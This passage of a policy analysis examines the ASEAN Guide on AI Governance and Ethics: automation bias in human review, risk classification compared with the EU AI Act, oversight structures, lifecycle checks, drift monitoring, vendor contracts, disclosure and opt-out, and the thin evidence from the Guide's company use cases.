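| How will you identify and reduce risks after deployment? | "We monitor the model regularly." | "The head of credit risk has officers reassess 150 random refusals each quarter. If more than 15% are wrong, she suspends the model." |
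| Will you test the system on different demographic groups? | "Yes." | "Yes. In March, 8% of men's refusals and 12% of women's were wrong. The data team will report on the cause by 30 June." |

An auditor could ask for the March sample, the log or the June report. The weak answers give the auditor nothing to check.

### Do reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

ASEAN warns of automation bias, or the "rubber stamping risk", in which a person gets so used to approving a system's accurate outputs that they miss the occasional error. Reviewers should understand what influenced a recommendation and take the time to assess it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, but notes that its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and people's accountability.

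*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports a hiring experiment in which 528 people completed 1,526 résumé-screening scenarios. Each scenario gave them four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. The researchers simulated AI recommendations with different degrees of racial bias. Without AI, or with neutral recommendations, participants chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the AI favored one group, they chose that group's candidates up to 90% of the time. The researchers had matched the main candidates for quality, so participants had little reason to reject any single recommendation. The bias was visible mainly across many cases, so a reviewer who sees one case at a time could easily miss it.

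People can also accept more AI errors when correcting them takes effort. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check supposed AI readings of carbon emissions in company reports. The researchers randomly varied whether participants had to supply a correction when they flagged an error, whether the first three suggestions were right, and whether accuracy earned a bonus. Participants who had to supply corrections accepted more wrong suggestions, and the bonus had no consistent effect. People who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably, but the researchers measured that attitude rather than assigning it, so it may not be the cause.

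These two experiments may exaggerate the problem because their participants were not professionals doing their own jobs. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four studies that did not find it used experts on tasks that fitted their work. Among the nine that did, the evidence was much weaker in those that also used experts on such tasks.

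However, expertise only partly protects people from being misled by AI. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. When a suggestion was wrong, the most experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and the least experienced readers' from 79.7% to 19.8%. Good systems may also make experts careless. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) cites a study in which experienced recruiters did worse than novices when both had higher-quality AI.

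The closest evidence to the lender's case is a 2023 experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, reported by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The professionals chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants. Some professionals had no AI, some had a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and some had a discriminatory model that used gender and nationality. They were no more likely to follow the fair model than the discriminatory one, even though the researchers told them which model they were using. The discriminatory model favoured men and led the professionals to discriminate against women. The fair model reduced gender bias but not nationality bias.

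Even when the model's recommendation clearly favoured one applicant, these professionals chose that person only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion. Most participants would have earned more by following the model, but they overruled it, partly to suit their own preferences. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes from the study that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination. It recommends setting clear rules on when to override AI and giving decision-makers data on their own performance.

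The lender should therefore measure how well its officers review cases. It could add 100 refusals that it knows to be wrong to their queue. If they caught 40, a review of every refusal would correct about 480 of the 1,200 errors and leave 720. To improve on that, the lender could have officers record their own view before they see the model's recommendation, and make it as easy to overrule a refusal as to confirm one. It should also compare overrides by gender and ethnicity, where the law allows, in case officers are adding bias.

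### The EU's alternative: bans and lists

In the European Union, the lender could find its risk category in the EU AI Act instead of relying on a threshold. The Act lists the assessment of individuals' creditworthiness as a high-risk use, along with certain uses in areas such as recruitment, education and policing. It bans some practices, including social scoring. Tomofuji (2026), in *AI Laws and Guidelines Around the World*, notes that the European model may have influenced the Guide, but that the Guide neither prohibits any category of AI nor defines which systems are high-risk.

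Lists are predictable because a lender cannot lower its risk tier by choosing a convenient threshold, its competitors have the same duties, and an outsider can check whether a use is on the list. Bans also deal with uses that are objectionable even when they work as intended. For example, if a government scores citizens on their loyalty, having a conscientious official review each score doesn't solve the problem.

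But lists can miss new dangers and burden harmless systems in a listed field. The EU's high-risk list does not include investment advice, for example, so it would miss the stock-picking system that destabilises a market. A deployer following the Guide would have to consider the effect of thousands of people using that system at once. The Guide's method also suits ASEAN because it has no legislature to write a list and keep it up to date.

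The main objection to the Guide's method is that the organisation that profits from a system also decides how risky it is. ASEAN could reduce this problem without a law by publishing a short list of uses that count as high risk unless the deployer can show otherwise. Until then, a cautious deployer can treat the EU's list of high-risk uses as a minimum and use the Guide's matrix to look for risks the list omits.

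Fong proposes classifying risks by relative harm, as Thailand and the EU do, and using the categories to decide when safeguards should apply. She suggests phasing in the safeguards because organisations would struggle to introduce everything in the Guide at once, and small firms bear higher compliance costs per employee than large ones. Alternatives are to classify systems by how much sensitive data they collect, or to concentrate on industries that rely heavily on AI, such as finance and healthcare.

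Phasing would make the Guide more affordable, but these criteria can conflict. A hospital's appointment scheduler uses sensitive data in a high-priority industry, yet a mistake may only mean rebooking an appointment. Harm is the better criterion because the safeguards are meant to prevent it. To use it, governments would have to agree on what counts as serious harm, which the risk matrix leaves to each deployer. Fong wants the proposed ASEAN working group to set its priorities by potential harm, so the group would be a natural place to start working towards that agreement.

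## Running the framework: oversight, lifecycle and communication

After a deployer decides how much control people should keep over an AI system, it has to put someone in charge, build or buy the system, monitor it and inform the people it affects. The other three parts of the ASEAN Guide's framework cover these tasks. The six use cases in Annex B show the kind of arrangement ASEAN has in mind but offer little evidence that it works.

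### Who oversees AI inside the organisation

The ASEAN Guide lets deployers set up a new governance structure or extend an existing one, such as a risk committee. One option is a central ethics board, with members from fields such as law, philosophy, technology and privacy, which gives independent advice and writes standards for other teams. Another is to leave most decisions to the teams that run each system, which suits a business that has to adapt quickly. A central board applies the same standard to every team but can delay decisions. Local teams decide faster, but their launch dates give them a reason to play down risks.

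Escalation is a compromise in which teams decide low-risk cases themselves and pass riskier ones to a body with more authority. It needs written criteria for which cases to pass on, because otherwise the people who want to launch a system also decide whether anyone else examines it. For example, a lender could require that any model able to refuse a loan go to its risk committee.

The Guide also calls for trained staff and support from senior management. Annex A suggests that business staff set the system's goals and check that it behaves consistently with them, while technical staff handle data, security and errors. An organisation should also name the person who can switch the system off, a role missing from the Guide's list.

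Aboitiz Group, a Philippine conglomerate with interests in power, banking and food, chose a centralised structure in which a management committee must vet all AI-related processes and decisions. The committee includes the chief risk officer, the data protection officer, the chief marketing officer and senior managers with a stake in AI projects. Aboitiz assesses risks before development and again before deployment, focusing on how AI decisions affect individuals. The committee is presumably senior enough to stop a project. But its listed members are all insiders, some may be judging their own projects, and vetting everything could leave them little time for the riskiest systems.

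Singapore's Smart Nation Group describes a lighter system for government products built on large language models. A team can experiment internally without approval. It needs approval from a central AI workgroup before beta testing, when people outside the team first try the product, and again before full deployment. For each approval, the team fills in a form, and the workgroup's members comment on it concurrently to save time.

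Under the Singaporean rules, products that retrieve facts are considered riskier than those that help with language tasks, and products used by the public are considered riskier than those used only by officials. Teams should protect public products against manipulation, such as by having testers attack them and limiting how many queries a user can send. Users see on-screen reminders to check the output.

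The two gates keep the burden on early experiments low and require a review before the product reaches outsiders. But an internal experiment can still misuse personal data, and the case describes no third gate for products that change after release.

### The cost to small firms

The Guide says that a central board may be "too onerous for smaller companies" and suggests that they focus on managing the risks such a board would address. A ten-person firm could do this with a list of its AI systems, a named person responsible for each, and an outside reviewer for any system that could cause serious harm.

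Even this costs money, and Fong argues that the smallest firms spend the most on compliance per employee, though large firms spend more in total. Large firms can spread the cost of tools over many employees and have their own specialists, while small ones may have to hire consultants. If governing one system costs $20,000 a year, that is $20 per employee in a firm of 1,000 and $2,000 in a firm of ten. Fong's evidence is a study of compliance with data protection rules, so it supports the general pattern but gives no figure for AI governance.

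Specialists are also scarce. In a survey that Fong cites, 41% of openings in privacy compliance and technical privacy roles took more than three months to fill. She suggests matching grants or temporary tax breaks for training.

Shared tools might also help. Singapore plans to promote them among the region's firms when it chairs ASEAN, according to Baharudin's *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows* (2026). Its aim is to get more small firms to use AI, but one thorough test of a shared tool could also serve hundreds of firms. Each firm would still have to check that the tool suited its own customers.

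### The five stages of the lifecycle

ASEAN divides the life of an AI system into five stages and expects teams to return to earlier stages as they learn more. The table gives the main check and a typical failure for each stage.

| Stage | Main check | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Problem definition | Would AI improve on the current process, and what are the risks? | The team builds a model where a simple rule would do |
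| Data collection and processing | Are the data lawful, accurate, traceable and representative? | A purchased dataset has no clear origin or leaves out part of the population |
| Modelling | Does the model work on data it was not trained on? | The model learns quirks of the training data and fails on new cases |
| Outcome analysis | Does the system fulfil its purpose and treat groups fairly? | The model scores well on a technical measure that has little to do with the purpose |
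| Deployment and monitoring | Does the system still perform as well as it did in testing? | Conditions change and nobody notices |

The deployer should assess risks before anyone collects data, because it is cheaper to abandon a bad idea than a finished model.

The most detailed account of these stages comes from UCARE.AI, a Singaporean start-up whose software predicts a patient's hospital bill before admission. The company began with feasibility studies. It obtained consent to use personal data, anonymised clients' data at source and built its models from each client's own records. Two lead data scientists developed separate models for the same problem. Medical advisers then checked the outputs, the client tested the model blind, and hospital staff tried it before launch. The separate models and blind tests are particularly useful because they make it harder for developers to favour their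 own work.

UCARE.AI reports 82% accuracy in predicting bills at four Singapore hospitals but doesn't say how close a prediction had to be to count as accurate. The figure could mean that 82% of predictions came within 5% of the final bill, or within 30%, which on a S$10,000 bill is S$500 or S$3,000. The company also gives no baseline. If staff could already get 80% right by quoting the average price of a procedure, the software would add little. However, the hospital operator, Parkway, later guaranteed prices for six procedures, so it trusted the predictions enough to risk its own money.

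The company's claim about bias is weaker. The company contrasts its "objective and consistent machine predictions" with human bias but reports no bias test. A model could be consistent and still biased, for example if it always underestimated older patients' bills.

Gojek, an Indonesian platform for on-demand services and payments, uses AI to choose which customers receive promotions. Before deploying a new version of a model, it runs the model on a fixed set of data and checks that the results vary by no more than a set threshold. Using the same data makes versions easy to compare, and the test affects no customers. But the test cannot show how customers will respond to offers they have never received, or whether their habits have changed since the data were collected. Gojek therefore also tracks the model's performance after launch. Its data scientists retrain the model weekly, and campaign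 managers, who set the discounts and budgets, tell them when performance changes.

Gojek also counts customers' responses to promotions as "implicit feedback". It can learn from these responses which offers work, but not whether customers object to being targeted or what those who never get a discount think of the system.

### Data drift and feedback loops

Data drift is a change in the data a system receives after deployment, which can make its predictions worse. ASEAN asks deployers to define metrics and thresholds for monitoring but suggests no numbers. Lenders often use the population stability index, which compares the share of cases in each category when the model was trained, q, with the share now, p:

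PSI = Σ (p − q) × ln(p / q)

Suppose self-employed people made up 20% of a lender's applicants when it trained its model and make up 35% now. The index is 0.15 × ln(0.35/0.20) + (−0.15) × ln(0.65/0.80), or about 0.115. By a common rule of thumb, a value above 0.1 warrants a closer look and one above 0.25 warrants action. The index shows only that the mix of applicants has changed. The lender has to compare the model's predictions with actual repayments to find out whether it has become less accurate, and those repayments may take months to come in.

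The Guide recommends regular retraining on new data, but this can create a feedback loop if the data depend on the model's own decisions. If a lender's model wrongly refuses taxi drivers, the new data will contain no taxi drivers who repaid their loans, and the model will keep refusing them. The lender could approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse and accept some losses in return for better data. ASEAN leaves the choice of remedy to deployers.

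EY, a global professional services firm, rates each model as high, medium or low risk on grounds such as ethics, privacy, performance and compliance. The rating determines how much monitoring and human oversight the model gets. EY's software platform tracks each model's inputs and outputs, together with reference data, to detect when the model needs retraining or rebuilding. This is a sensible way to catch drift, but the case gives no threshold for a risk tier or an alert, and no example of a model that EY corrected. EY also advises clients on AI governance, so it has a commercial interest in presenting its methods well.

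### What to require from a vendor

A deployer that buys its system can carry out few of these checks without the developer's help. Under the Guide, the contract should allocate liability and could require the developer to provide:

- the sources and types of training data, and how the developer dealt with bias;
- an account of how the developer built, selected and tested the model, including its limitations;
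- details of the safeguards inside the model;
- help with explaining the system to users, and cooperation with joint audits.

These terms mostly describe the system at the time of purchase, but vendors update their products. *If AI Rules Must Wait, Southeast Asia Should Set the Terms* (Kashyap, 2026) argues that the time Vietnam's AI law gives companies to comply should be used to clarify which records banks, hospitals and ministries hold, what suppliers disclose, and who responds when a model changes or fails. A deployer can cover the same points in its contract by requiring notice of updates, time to retest the system before they take effect, and a deadline for reporting faults. Without such terms, a hospital could test one version of a cardiac arrest predictor and end up using another.

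A small firm has little power to negotiate with a large software company, and open-source models usually come with standard licences. In these cases, the Guide advises the deployer to work out what information is missing and how much it matters. Its example is a facial recognition developer that does not know which demographic groups an open-source model was trained on, and so may be unable to judge whether the model will work for the local population. The developer could test the model on a local sample or choose a different model.

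### Disclosure, review and opt-out

The framework applies the transparency principle to particular audiences. Website chatbot users should know that an algorithm is answering rather than a customer service agent. People affected by a decision should get more detail about how the system reached it. Employees need to know how AI will change their work, and the Guide recommends training to help them adapt.

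The Guide has no standard format for disclosure notices, so companies' notices are hard to compare. Singapore is taking first steps towards a voluntary "nutrition label" for AI apps (Goh, 2026, *Singapore taking first steps on ‘nutrition label’ for AI apps*), which could make comparison easier if many companies adopted it.

ASEAN also recommends a feedback channel, where people can ask questions, report problems and correct their personal data, and a decision review channel, where they can request a review of an AI decision that materially affected them. ASEAN considers human review reasonable where a fully automated decision may have a significant impact, but it sets no deadline and does not specify that the reviewer must be able to overturn the decision. A lender could show that its reviews are meaningful by publishing the number of requests, the typical wait and the share of decisions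 that reviewers changed.

An opt-out lets people avoid the AI system altogether. The Guide lists five factors for deciding whether to offer one:

- the degree of risk or harm to the individual;
- whether the decision is reversible;
- whether there is another way to make the decision;
- how complex and inefficient it would be to run two systems in parallel;
- technical feasibility.

The Guide does not rank these factors, so a deployer could cite inconvenience as a reason to refuse an opt-out even where the possible harm is serious. The deployer should at least estimate the extra work first. If 2% of a lender's 40,000 annual applicants opted out, and a loan officer needed half an hour for each, the reviews would take 400 hours a year. That is a modest amount of time if a wrongful refusal could close someone's business, but harder to justify for a shopping recommendation. The alternative must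 also be usable, since few people will choose a human decision that takes six weeks over an automated one that takes a minute. Where a deployer offers no opt-out, ASEAN asks it to seek feedback from the people affected.

The best example of feedback comes from Singapore's education ministry, which was developing an adaptive learning system for the national online learning portal. The system recommends exercises and resources to each student, and teachers can follow students' progress on a dashboard and add their own recommendations. The ministry consulted teachers, students and technical experts while planning, building and piloting the system. When teachers asked for more control over the material, it planned a new version that would let them add their own resources.

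The ministry's team also receives monthly reports on the system's accuracy and aims to keep it above a set threshold. The case does not give that threshold or state whether students learned more. It mentions neither an opt-out for students nor a way for parents to object.

### The use cases as evidence

The selection of cases is narrow. BowerGroupAsia's *ASEAN Announces Much-Anticipated Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* points out that three of the six come from Singapore and one each from the Philippines and Indonesia. The sixth, EY, is a global firm. None is specific to the other seven countries that were ASEAN members at the time, so the cases offer little evidence of how the framework would work where regulators and specialists are scarcer. The Smart Nation Group's case concerns language models, which fall outside the Guide's scope.

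The cases in the Guide describe practices that organisations had adopted before it was published. UCARE.AI, for example, modelled its governance on Singapore's Model Framework. The cases therefore cannot show what happens when an organisation adopts the ASEAN Guide. None reports a failure or compares results before and after a governance measure, so a reader cannot tell whether Aboitiz's committee or EY's risk tiers prevented any harm.

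ASEAN could fairly reply that the Guide labels these cases as illustrations. A company that has never set up an approval process can copy Singapore's two gates without proof that they reduce harm, and the education ministry's response to teachers is a useful example. But the illustrations would be more helpful if they included mistakes. A company would learn more from an account of a model that Gojek withdrew, and how it discovered the problem, than from the statement that Gojek monitors its models.

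### Have companies used the Guide since?

The Guide recommended a compendium of cases showing how organisations had put it into practice. ASEAN's Responsible AI Roadmap for 2025–2030, drafted in 2024 with US funding, still left this as future work. It asked for both successful and unsuccessful experiences, which would correct the main weakness of the original six cases. Work on a regional repository was scheduled for 2025 under a programme with the US aid agency USAID, but the US government closed USAID that year, which may have disrupted the plan. There was no sign of a published compendium by early December 2026.

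The Expanded Guide of 2025 contains four more cases, but they don't fill the gap. Two of them began before ministers endorsed the original Guide: the consultancy Accenture started its responsible AI programme in 2022, and the Vietnamese company VinAI launched its language model PhoGPT in 2023. The other two are a Singaporean toolkit for testing language models and a Thai project to build one. Accenture's case gives some figures, but they measure how much the firm did, not whether the programme reduced harm. ASEAN reports that the firm rolled out basic training across its 750,000 staff, offered deeper ethics training to the 30,000 most involved with AI, and evaluated thousands of projects and applications.

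Some companies in the region describe similar practices. ThaiBev, a Thai drinks company, assesses risks before it deploys AI and regularly reviews how its staff use it. According to Bangchak's *responsible artificial intelligence program*, the Thai energy company chooses suppliers that meet recognised standards and requires staff to accept rules on proper use. Both approaches are compatible with the Guide, but they are also commonly recommended elsewhere, so they don't show that either company used it.

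No company is clearly known to have adopted the Guide and measured the results, though some may have used it without announcing it. The ASEAN business advisory council's *Advancing Responsible AI ASEAN’s Collective Approach* acknowledges that "blueprints alone are not enough" and that their impact depends on implementation. To provide evidence of the Guide's impact, a compendium would need to record what each organisation changed because of it, what the change cost, and how errors or complaints compared before and after.
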